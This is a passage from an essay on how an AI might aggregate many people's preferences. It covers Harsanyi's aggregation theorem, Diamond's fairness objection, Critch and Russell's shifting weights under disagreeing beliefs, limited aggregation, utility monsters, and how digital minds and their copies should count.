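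Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result assumes four consistency conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory. *Completeness* means that any two prospects can be compared. *Transitivity* means that if A is no worse than B, and B is no worse than C, then A is no worse than C. *Continuity* means that no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit. *Independence* means that mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two is better. For example, if you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water.

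None of these assumptions mentions adding people's utilities.

### Ann, Bob and the fruit

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the sum for two people, Ann and Bob, sharing out fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann also likes apples, and Bob likes strawberries. How good is it, overall, to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

Each person has a utility scale on which a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is the probability $a$ that makes the apple exactly as good for her as a gamble that gives her a banana with that probability and a coconut otherwise. In this example, $a$ is 0.8 and Bob's utility for a strawberry, $s$, is 0.6.

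The moral scale works the same way. Giving both people bananas scores 1, and giving both coconuts scores 0. By ex ante Pareto, every other way of sharing the fruit falls between them. Giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry therefore has some moral utility $x$, which we need to find.

Now compare two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
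| Opposite luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut under either toss, so the two tosses are equally good for her. They are equally good for Bob too, since he has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut either way. By ex ante Pareto, the tosses are equally good overall.

The shared-luck toss is worth half of $x$, because tails is worth 0. The opposite-luck toss is worth half the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". The two tosses have equal value, so doubling both sides shows that $x$ is the sum of the values of those two outcomes.

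In "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob", Bob has his worst fruit. If we hold that fixed and vary only Ann's, nobody but Ann is affected, so the moral ranking has to follow hers. Giving her the apple is then as good as a gamble with a chance $a$ of giving her a banana instead and otherwise a coconut. Let $w$ be the moral utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. The apple is then worth $a$ times $w$. By the same reasoning, Bob's strawberry is worth $s$ times $v$, where $v$ is the moral utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. So

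$$x = w\,a + v\,s.$$

If $w$ and $v$ are both 0.5, the apple and the strawberry together score 0.7. The formula must also give 1 when both people get bananas, so $w$ and $v$ always add up to 1.

The coin tosses lead to adding because probabilities of separate outcomes add up, and ex ante Pareto requires us to treat shared luck and opposite luck as equally good. An egalitarian would dispute this requirement, although Harsanyi called his assumptions "almost trivial". Egalitarians care about how people's outcomes compare, and the opposite-luck toss always leaves one person with a coconut while the other gets something nice, which the shared-luck toss never does.

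The derivation also assumes that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. This fails when Ana and Ben are in the same room, because she can't have music while he has silence. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless, because an ethical theory can consider cases that are merely logically possible. Mathematicians have proved a version of the theorem without the assumption, although more than one set of weights may then fit the same moral ranking.

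### Which weights, and what the numbers measure

The argument does not determine $w$. An AI that weighted Ann at 0.99 and Bob at 0.01 would satisfy every assumption. According to Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), Harsanyi saw in 1955 that each observer would have a personal set of weights. He later proposed choosing everyone's utility scale so that the weights came out equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that no assumption of the theorem justifies this.

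To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applying it requires comparing Ann's level with Bob's, which brings back the problem of putting people on one scale. Harsanyi argued that anyone who satisfies his assumptions must act *as if* they could compare people, even if they lack the facts to do so. This also applies to an AI, but it means only that the AI will use some set of weights, which may be unfair.

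Harsanyi had another argument, in which an observer chooses as though equally likely to turn out to be anyone in society. These equal chances give everyone equal weight. But the observer has to rely on extended preferences, which differ between people like Olga and Neil.

Even with equal weights, it is unclear what the theorem adds up. John Broome calls this the standard objection, and the economist Amartya Sen pressed it against Harsanyi for years. The utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles. Suppose someone prefers a certain \$500 to a coin toss for \$1,000 or nothing. Their utility then rises more from \$0 to \$500 than from \$500 to \$1,000. This could be because the first \$500 would satisfy them more than the second, or just because they dislike risk.

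So a system can maximise the sum of utilities without maximising the sum of well-being. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, utility is the square root of well-being.

| Well-being of the two people | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Total well-being is the same in each case, but the sum of utilities is higher when well-being is distributed more equally. This is *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. It is compatible with all of Harsanyi's assumptions, so the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism.

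Harsanyi's argument does establish a link between risk and inequality. If people should be cautious when gambling with their own well-being, a moral ranking should be averse to inequality to the same degree. Getting from this link to utilitarianism requires what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for you than another exactly when its average well-being is higher. An even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it would then be just as good for you as keeping what you have, which is hard to believe. Broome responds that well-being has no exact amounts until we define them. Similarly, someone who says that one box is twice the size of another could mean its height or its volume, so we have to choose a measure. We could define amounts of well-being to match utilities, which would make utilitarianism true partly by definition.

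Mongin and Pivato think critics have overstated the objection. It shows only that utilities *might* not measure strength of preference or well-being, and economists have found further axioms that would connect utilities to these quantities.

For a machine like Russell's, which counts preferences and not well-being, attitudes to risk still affect who gets what. Suppose Ana and Ben both have middling lives, and the AI scores each person's worst life as 0 and their best as 1. Ana is cautious and would give up her present life only for a gamble with at least an 80% chance of her best life and otherwise her worst, so her present life scores 0.8. Ben is bold and would accept a 20% chance, so his scores 0.2. If the AI can raise one of them to their best life, it will choose Ben, who gains 0.8 to Ana's 0.2. If one of them has to fall to their worst, it will choose Ben again, because he loses 0.2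 and Ana would lose 0.8. He might regard that as a fair reflection of his values, or object that he agreed to take risks with his own life, not to bear other people's losses.

### A fair coin

The economist Peter Diamond attacked a different part of the argument, the assumption that the moral ranking obeys independence, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Suppose a government has one indivisible good to give, and two people have equal claims to it.

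| Policy | Person A's average utility | Person B's average utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin for it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total is the same whether the system gives the good to A or tosses a coin between A and B, so a system that maximises the sum is indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives B a "fair shake". The independence axiom rules out that preference, because if giving the good to A is exactly as good as giving it to B, any gamble between the two must be exactly as good as either.

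At least one court has sided with Diamond's intuition. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge thought the crew should have drawn lots, which he considered the fairest method and the only one that guards against partiality.

Harsanyi replied that a moral ranking should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, including independence. Sen answered that this begs the question, since Diamond's example tests whether independence is one of those standards. Harsanyi (1975) gave a more interesting reply in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*. He pointed out that accidents of birth and personal history have already distributed advantages at random, and asked why a lottery run by bureaucrats should be any fairer than this "great biological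 lottery".

Epstein and Segal agree that a natural lottery can be as fair as an artificial one. They think a coin toss helps only if the options are equally good at the time, and the options may not be equally good if one person has already had a better chance than the other. That seems a good answer to Harsanyi. Ben may have been as likely as Ana to be born a music lover, but this is a poor reason for an AI to play music every evening when it could toss a coin.

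Another worry is that if a toss is fairer than simply choosing A, it should still be fairer after A has won, so the government would have to keep tossing forever. Epstein and Segal reply that the first toss changes the situation, because B has now had a chance. To act on this, a system has to keep a record of the chances people had. In their example, there is one unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money, worth 2 to a person who gets one and 3 to a person who gets both. The system maximises the product of the two people's average utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money.

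Suppose person 1 wins the health. If the system applied its rule again, it would break the plan and give person 2 all the money, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. To keep to the plan, it has to give person 1 extra weight because person 1 would have done badly if the coin had landed the other way, whereas a system that adds utilities never has to keep track of how people would have fared in outcomes that didn't happen.

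An AI that follows people's preferences can answer Diamond's objection more simply. If B wants a fair chance for its own sake, losing after a toss is better for B than never being considered. B's utilities already reflect that difference, so the toss has the higher total. The objection applies in full only if a fair chance matters even when nobody cares about having one.

### Which assumption to give up

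A system that doesn't maximise any weighted sum must violate at least one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose an AI favours whoever is worse off, and Ana and Ben share a room. Music gives Ana 10 and Ben 2, silence gives Ana 2 and Ben 10, and quiet music gives each of them 5.

The AI could take the lower of Ana's and Ben's scores in each outcome and then average over the outcomes. A coin toss between music and silence would score 2, so the AI would choose quiet music, which scores 5. But Ana and Ben would both prefer the toss, which gives each of them 6 on average. This AI obeys expected utility theory but violates ex ante Pareto, because it overrules a preference that everyone shares.

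Alternatively, the AI could average each person's scores before taking the lower one. The toss would then score 6 and win. But music alone and silence alone each score 2, and a toss between two equally good options shouldn't be better than both. This AI follows Ana and Ben's preferences but violates independence. The same choice arises for a welfare floor, which can guarantee either people's actual welfare or only their expected welfare.

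An absolute protection, such as the right to life in Russell's reply to Gardels, violates continuity as well. If no amount of benefit could outweigh even a tiny chance of a wrongful death, the AI's ranking would have no utility function of the usual kind. The AI would also overrule people who accept small risks of death for convenience, as nearly everyone does when travelling by car.

The remaining option is to drop the assumption that individuals obey expected utility theory. Experiments that Li cites suggest that many don't. If Ben values an even chance of getting his way more than half as much as being certain of it, adding up the value of each person's prospects can favour a coin toss after all. But the AI then needs another way to measure those values, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's method no longer applies.

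### When people disagree about the facts

So far, everyone has agreed on the probabilities. The forum post *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that in real situations we often have no idea what the probabilities are. People then rely on their own beliefs, and Harsanyi's theorem fails. Mongin and Pivato prove a result for two people who each have their own probabilities and utilities. If the two people agree about at least one pair of prospects, and both they and the moral ranking satisfy the usual axioms and ex ante Pareto, they can want different things only if their beliefs are identical.

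In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what an AI would have to do to satisfy ex ante Pareto anyway. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet.

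An AI with fixed weights never chooses the bet. If it gives Alice more than two thirds of the weight, it always gives her the whole cake, and if it gives her less than a third, it always gives the cake to Bob. In between, it splits the cake. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that under any policy with fixed weights, even one that gives Alice exactly one third or two thirds, at least one of the two expects to do worse than under the bet.

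What works is to let the weights change as evidence comes in. Once the system has observed $o$, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[u_A \mid o, a] + w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[u_B \mid o, a].$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the starting weights, $P_A(o)$ is the probability Alice gave to what the system observed, and $E_A$ is the average utility she expects, given her own beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weight, and Alice puts the chance of rain at 0.9 while Bob puts it at 0.1. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If the forecasts stay the same, a second rainy day would make the ratio 81 to 1, and a dry one would return it to 1 to 1.

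This follows from how people judge a plan in advance. To find her average utility from a plan, Alice multiplies her utility from each possible outcome by the probability she gives it, then adds the results. What the plan does if it rains therefore counts for 0.9 in her judgement and 0.1 in Bob's. The best plan serves mainly Alice when it rains and mainly Bob when it doesn't, because that is when each cares most about what it does. In the cake example, if the cake is red, Alice's share of the weight rises to 0.9, above the two thirds at which she gets the whole cake. If they had each been only 60% sure, her share would have been 0.6 and the robot would still have split the cake.

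When people have the same beliefs, their probabilities are equal and cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights. Pareto optimality doesn't determine the starting weights, whether or not people have the same beliefs. Critch notes that serving one person and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal, so the parties would still have to bargain over the weights.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small version of such a system. It moved around a simulated frozen lake that contained a goal for each of two people. The first person believed that every move would work, while the second believed that a fifth of moves would slip. In a world without slipping, the system first headed for the second person's goal. It turned towards the first person's goal after eight successful moves, which the first person's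 belief made about six times as likely as the second's did. In a slippery world, the first move slipped. The first person had considered that impossible, so their weight fell to zero.

### Whether this respects the person who was wrong

The plan arguably respects Bob because he would have chosen it. By his own beliefs when the AI was set up, it was better for him than any fixed-weight division that Alice would also have accepted. Critch writes that the parties must accept the shifting weights or forgo Pareto improvements. An AI that refused to settle such bets would overrule two adults' judgment about their own prospects.

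On the other hand, Bob loses influence over the music because he was wrong about the weather, even though there was nothing mistaken about what he wanted. The losses also compound. Suppose it rains on 60% of the days in a year, and every day Alice gives a 60% chance of rain and Bob gives 50%. By the end of the year, her preferences count more than 1,500 times as much as his. His would barely affect anything the AI did, although his forecasts were only slightly worse than hers. A person who was certain of something false would lose all influence permanently, as happened on the frozen lake.

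The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because Alice and Bob want the bet for incompatible reasons. Mongin and Pivato call such cases *spurious unanimity*. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, their average utilities from the bet add up to 30, compared with 40 from splitting the cake. On any single forecast, at least one of them would do better with half a cake.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa, David Schmeidler and Dov Samet proposed following unanimous preferences only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. This again gives a sum with fixed weights, combined with an average of people's beliefs, and with equal weights it would split the cake. But people can agree on a probability and still be badly misled. An example adapted from Mongin and Pivato involves a broken boiler. Everyone knows that there is a 49% chance of fault 1, 2% of fault 2 and 49% of fault 3. One repair fixes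 faults 1 and 3, and another fixes only fault 2. Alice privately learns that it isn't fault 3, and Bob privately learns that it isn't fault 1. Each is now 96% sure that the first repair will work, so they both ask for it. An AI that knew what both had learned would know that it must be fault 2.

Critch and Russell exclude this case by assuming that the people know one another's beliefs and no longer want to change their own, an assumption they call critical. It might hold for two governments that have negotiated for months, but it won't hold for millions of users who have never discussed their beliefs with one another. Those users also haven't knowingly agreed to bet their influence on anything. Critch adds that people might misreport their beliefs to gain influence.

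An AI that used Harsanyi's informed preferences would avoid the shift. It would apply its own best forecast to everyone and keep the weights fixed, so Bob would lose no influence by being wrong about the rain. But it would also ignore his beliefs about the facts. Most people would probably accept that for the weather if the AI forecasts better than they do, but they might not accept it for beliefs they live by, such as the belief that prayer can heal the sick.

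## Whether a sum treats people as interchangeable

Harsanyi's theorem gives an AI a reason to add up utilities, but many critics of utilitarianism think the adding itself is the mistake. The philosopher John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Putting up with a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a year of toothache is a sensible trade within one life. Rawls objected that utilitarians reason about a whole society in the same way, as if its members were stages of a single life. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that using someone for other people's benefit ignores that he is a separate person with only one life.

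This *separateness of persons* objection combines at least three complaints, and no single reply answers them all.

One difference between trade-offs within a life and trade-offs between people is compensation. The person who suffers at the dentist's also gets the benefit. But if an AI plays music every evening because Ana cares most, her enjoyment doesn't compensate Ben for what he loses.

Suppose an AI that maximises total satisfaction can give 2,000 people a gain of 1 each, but only if one other person suffers a loss of 1,000. The total rises by 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, so the AI goes ahead. If a gain of 1 is a slightly shorter wait for a bus and a loss of 1,000 is going blind, then one person goes blind so that 2,000 others have shorter waits.

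Another complaint is that maximising a total treats people as containers for satisfaction. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote that, if only total pleasure counts, it is as if people and animals were "receptacles of something valuable". Breaking one wouldn't matter if its contents could be moved to another without spilling. This complaint is about a system's reasons, so it could be fair even if the system always made the right choice.

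The blog post *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who replied that equal concern for people means giving their interests equal weight. On his view, this means treating other people's interests as a prudent person treats his own present and future ones. That is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians care too little about people. It doesn't answer the objection about compensation, because a prudent person who accepts a loss now gets the benefit later, and Ben doesn't.

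Compensation is easier when different people bear the loss each time. Suppose the AI faces the same choice 2,001 times, and each of the 2,001 people bears the loss once. Everybody loses 1,000 once, gains 1 on the 2,000 other occasions, and ends up 1,000 better off. But an AI that maximises the total has no reason to rotate the loss, because the total is the same if one person loses every time and ends up more than two million worse off.

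### Valuing each person separately

The best reply to the complaint about containers comes from Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*. He imagines Connie, a utilitarian who has two poisoned people to treat and enough antidote for one. The total will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a \$20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with the critics that Connie is making a deep moral mistake. Banknotes are interchangeable because nobody wants a particular note for its own sake. Connie sees the two people the same way, as means to a large total.

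But a utilitarian doesn't have to think like Connie. On the view Chappell calls *token-monistic*, only total welfare is good in itself. On the *token-pluralistic* view, each person's happiness is good in itself, and equally weighty. A pluralist in Connie's position wants to save each person for that person's own sake, so she is torn rather than indifferent. When she accepts a harm to one person for the sake of a greater benefit to another, the benefit outweighs the harm without cancelling it. She therefore still has something to regret, unlike someone who spends \$5 to get \$10.

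Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who thinks the monistic view is a straw man. Total well-being just is everyone's well-being taken together, so it is hard to see how anyone could value the whole without valuing the parts. *Value Receptacles* gives an example of how someone could. Chappell doesn't care whether a massage is for his left foot or his right, if both would be equally pleasant. He wants the pleasure, and each foot matters only as a place to get some. Lazar may still be right that few utilitarians have ever thought of people only as places to get well-being.

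Most of us wouldn't think it good for someone to die in their prime so that a slightly happier person could take their place. Chappell suggests that a utilitarian can count the thwarting of a person's plans and projects as bad in itself. If the thwarted plans count as a loss of 20, replacing a life worth 100 with one worth 101 lowers the total by 19. A replacement worth 130 would still raise the total, so this approach rules out some replacements but not all.

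This answers part of the objection. Chappell's pluralist doesn't see people as containers. She also admits that Ben's loss remains a loss that Ana's enjoyment doesn't repay, which partly answers the complaint about compensation. But she still makes the trade, and still lets one person go blind for the sake of 2,000 small gains. Chappell's argument is about the attitude behind the choice, and he accepts that critics may still reject what utilitarianism requires people to do.

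That makes the reply less useful for an AI than for a person. A system that keeps only the total will choose the same action every time as one that keeps a separate score for each person and adds them up. The separate scores would let the system tell Ben what he had lost and why, but it would make it up to him later only if doing so happened to raise the total.

In a later forum post, *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that a view fully respects separate persons only if it treats the torture and death of five people as five times worse than that of one. This is persuasive when the harms are alike, because the fifth victim has as much to lose as the first. It is less persuasive about the bus passengers, because you can think that five deaths are five times as bad as one and still deny that enough short waits together matter as much as someone's sight.

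### Stopping small gains from adding up

If people who are worse off get extra weight, as in prioritarianism, it takes more small gains to outweigh one person's large loss, but enough of them still do. If a loss of 1,000 counts ten times over, 10,001 people gaining 1 each outweigh it, instead of 1,001. Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons*, argues that prioritarianism fails to take the distinction between persons seriously in ways strikingly similar to utilitarianism.

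*Limited aggregation* allows some claims to add up but not others. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two widely shared judgements. The first is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. The second is that we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. A plain sum fits only the first judgement, and a rule that always helps whoever has most at stake fits only the second.

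Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, fits both. Tomlin sets it out in *On Limited Aggregation*. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to be helped. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The system then adds up the relevant claims on each side and chooses the side with the larger sum.

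Suppose that "strong enough" means at least a tenth as strong, and that everyone starts at the same level. A claim of 1,000 then excludes any competing claim below 100. The 2,000 claims of 1 don't count, so the AI protects the one person, as it would if two billion people had claims of 1. If five people stood to gain 250 each, their claims would count and total 1,250, so the AI would let the one person lose 1,000. The principle limits what can outweigh a person's loss, but it doesn't protect anyone absolutely.

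The obvious weakness is the cut-off, which lets eleven people with 100 each at stake outweigh the loss, but not a billion people with 99 each. The philosopher Joe Horton found a more serious problem, which arises when an AI combines two choices into one.

| Choice | Side A | Side B | Sum of relevant claims | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 300 people with 10 each | 20 people with 100 each | 3,000 against 2,000 | A |
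| Second choice | 2 people with 1,000 each | 1 person with 950 | 2,000 against 950 | A |
| Both together | All 302 people | All 21 people | 2,000 against 2,950 | B |

Side A wins both choices when the AI makes them separately. When the AI combines them, side B wins, because the 300 claims of 10 no longer count once there is a claim of 950 on the other side. The table also shows another fault, which is that side B goes from losing the first choice to winning the combined one, even though combining them adds two claims of 1,000 to side A and only one of 950 to side B.

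In *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart thinks that the second of these results would be devastating, but that some versions of limited aggregation avoid it. The simple rule of one tenth evidently doesn't. No version can avoid the reversal that comes from combining two choices, but Hart considers that reversal tolerable.

It may be tolerable for a doctor who rarely faces such choices. An AI that manages services for millions of people makes them constantly, and somebody has to decide which ones to treat as a single policy. That person can sometimes decide who wins. Judging each choice separately also causes problems, because the AI would reject every one of the 2,001 rounds even though the whole series would leave everybody better off.

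These are real costs, but adding everything up has its own. As Hart notes elsewhere, enough fleeting itches would then outweigh a death.

### Utility monsters

Maximising a sum can also sacrifice many people for one individual. Nozick imagined a *utility monster* that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. He thought utilitarianism would require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". If a meal gives each human 10 units of satisfaction and the monster 10,000, an AI that maximises the total gives every meal to the monster.

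Limited aggregation can make this worse. Suppose the monster would gain 1,000,000 from resources that 2,000 people need to survive, and that each of them would lose 1,000. A plain sum protects the people, because their losses total 2,000,000, which is more than the monster would gain. Under the rule of one tenth, a claim must reach 100,000 to count against the monster's, so none of theirs count. Voorhoeve's principle strengthens the claims of those who are worse off, but here it would have to make each person's claim 100 times stronger for any of them to count.

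Whether such a monster is possible depends on how the AI puts different minds on one scale. If utilities only represent preferences, dividing all of the monster's numbers by 1,000 turns it into an ordinary creature that wants the same things. Zero-to-one scaling rules monsters out by capping every mind's gain at 1, while equal-variance scaling can create them, as with the person who wants exactly one future out of $10^{20}$. The idea of a monster makes most sense for pleasure, since one mind might feel a thousand times as much of it as another.

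In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) accept that giving everyone an equal say mostly rules out monsters with superhumanly strong preferences. But they object that a digital thermostat might then get as much say as a person, and that equal weighting ignores the emotional signs by which we usually judge how much someone wants something. Powerful agents might also refuse to cooperate on terms that gave them no more than the powerless. Setting weights by bargaining power would deal with this last problem, but they think it comes perilously close to "might makes right".

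### Minds that are cheap to satisfy

An equal say limits how much one mind can gain, but not how efficiently it can turn resources into that gain or how many such minds there are. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe several ways in which digital minds could become one. Digital minds might run thousands of times faster than human brains, so that each had thousands of years of experience in a calendar year. They might also need far fewer resources to stay alive. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life.

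Satisfied preferences could also be easy to create. A designer could build a mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist, and it would be fully satisfied from the start. An AI that counted every satisfied mind could raise its total by filling computers with minds like this. Adding up preferences faces this problem even if nobody settles whether machines can feel, since it is easier to say that a machine has preferences than that it has experiences.

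Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. They recommend a compromise instead. Giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans would achieve about 99.99% of what a utilitarian wants. It might also give humans 90% or more of what they want, because digital minds could make the world much richer. This seems a sensible bargain between people with different moral views, but an AI that maximised the total would reject it to gain the remaining 0.01%.

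The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the paper for blurring two cases, one mind that outweighs a human and many minds that do so together. The criticism is fair, and it matters here because a cap on each mind's score doesn't prevent many minds from outweighing a human together.

Experts also seem to expect crowds of digital minds rather than a few with enormous capacities for welfare. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. The median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 7.5% of digital minds' total welfare would belong to those with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The most common estimate was zero. Some respondents doubted that "1,000 times" meant anything.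 The median forecasts also suggested that digital minds together could match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. These forecasts are guesses about minds that may never exist, and the respondents probably take the possibility of such minds more seriously than most experts do.

Adding up pleasure and pain may lead to such conclusions even without digital minds. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that there are about $10^{19}$ insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined capacity equals that of $10^{13}$ humans, more than 1,000 times the human population. One of the two philosophers is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve the priority they usually get, while the other would rather reject or qualify any principle that implies this.

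### How much a copy should count

Digital minds could also copy themselves, which would multiply the weight of whatever they want. Suppose Ben is a digital mind who makes nine copies of himself before the AI decides how to use the one room. All ten Bens want silence, and everyone scores 10 for their own choice and 2 for any other.

| Rule | Music | Silence | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every copy | 32 | 104 | 32 |
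| Divide one share among the ten Bens | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Count only those who existed before the copying | 14 | 14 | 14 |

If copies can feel, the natural rule is to count every one, since ten minds in pain seem worse than one, even if they are identical. But this rule gives the most weight to whoever copies fastest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about politics, where "one AI instance, one vote" would give most of the power to the digital beings that copied themselves most rapidly. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) considers how to prevent this, using the example of a rich AI who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. A waiting period would only delay the problem. Schwitzgebel calculates that even if each AI could copy itself just once a year, the population could grow a thousandfold in a decade.

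It may also be unclear how many minds there are to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that the same hardware and software can play many roles, which makes it hard to tell one digital mind from another. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that the number of conscious subjects need not be a definite whole number.

Dividing one share among the copies removes the incentive to make them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicated themselves might have to share their vote with their duplicates. They don't think such limits have to discriminate against machines, since we would probably restrict human reproduction too if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor.

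Making copies share one place in the sum becomes a problem when they grow apart. Schwitzgebel describes an AI called Shriya whose duplicate stays at home with their newborn while she works in a laboratory. Over time they develop different memories, skills and values, but each would still have only half a share. If a million copies shared one place, torturing one of them would count for a millionth as much as torturing a human. Sharing can also reduce the weight given to the original's wishes. Suppose a company had copied Ben without asking him, and the nine copies came to prefer talk. Ben would have only a tenth of a share, so the total for silence would fall from 14 to 6.8, although he wanted it as much as ever.

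Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, offer a reason for treating identical copies as one. If a mind's welfare consists in fulfilling its goals and commitments, copies with the same goals have the same interests, so what is at stake grows as the copies diverge, not in proportion to their number. Yoshizawa and Kanai limit this argument to theories that base welfare on desires or agency, and say that if welfare depends on experience, each copy may have to count separately. They don't give a formula for weighing copies that have partly diverged.

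Any such formula could be abused. Ben could give his nine copies different memories, hobbies and tastes in food while making sure they all still wanted silence. They would then count as different minds, and he would get the room after all. To stop him, the AI would have to ask whether the copies had formed the preference independently, rather than how similar they were overall. Even that might not be enough, since human children get many of their preferences from their parents, and their votes don't count for less because of it.

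Counting only existing people removes the AI's reason to create minds that are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". But if somebody else creates such minds, they then exist and have claims like anyone else. The AI could keep ignoring them only by counting just those who existed before a fixed date, which would also exclude human babies born after it.

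The strict version has other consequences that few people would accept. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. It also gives an AI no reason to avoid creating a mind that would do nothing but suffer. Some philosophers fix this second problem by counting bad new lives but not good ones. A milder version gives existing people extra weight, but somebody has to choose that weight, and enough new minds could still outweigh the existing people.

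Which of these rules is right probably depends on what is being counted. If all ten Bens are in pain, there is a strong case for counting all ten. If they all want the same room to be silent, it is much less clear that the wish deserves ten times the weight because one mind copied itself. An AI would therefore need to treat feelings and preferences separately. It would also need to control copying before the copies exist, because limiting their influence afterwards may wrong them.

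Replacing the sum with individual rights wouldn't remove the difficulty. Schwitzgebel compares utility monsters, which are a problem for totals, with "fission-fusion monsters", which can divide and merge at will. Fission-fusion monsters are a problem for rights, because a right has to belong to an individual, and it may be impossible to say how many individuals there are.

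## Preferences about other people

An AI could know exactly how many people there are, give each the same weight, and still end up treating some as worth more than others, because people have preferences about one another. In the three-room example, Ana hated the thought of Ben sitting in silence, and the AI raised the total by playing music in his room. Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher who described rights as trumps, called preferences like hers *external preferences*. They are about how other people live or fare, whereas a personal preference is for your own enjoyment of some good or opportunity.

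The same policy can satisfy both a person's preferences about their own life and their preferences about other people. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) retells Dworkin's example of a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might support the rule because it improves his chances, because he despises black people, or for both reasons.

To see what external preferences do to a total, let $p_j$ be how well person $j$'s life satisfies their personal preferences. Let $c_{ij}$ be the amount that person $i$ gains for each point that $j$ gains, which is positive if $i$ likes $j$ and negative if $i$ hates $j$. Person $i$'s utility is then

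$$u_i = p_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}\,p_j.$$

Adding up everyone's utilities and collecting the terms for each person gives

$$\sum_i u_i = \sum_j \Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}\Big)\,p_j.$$

The AI gives every utility function equal weight, but Ben's personal satisfaction has a multiplier that depends on how other people feel about him. If 2,000 people each lose 0.001 points for every point Ben gains, his multiplier is 1 − 2 = −1. The AI can then raise the total by making Ben's life worse, even though none of the 2,000 cares very much.

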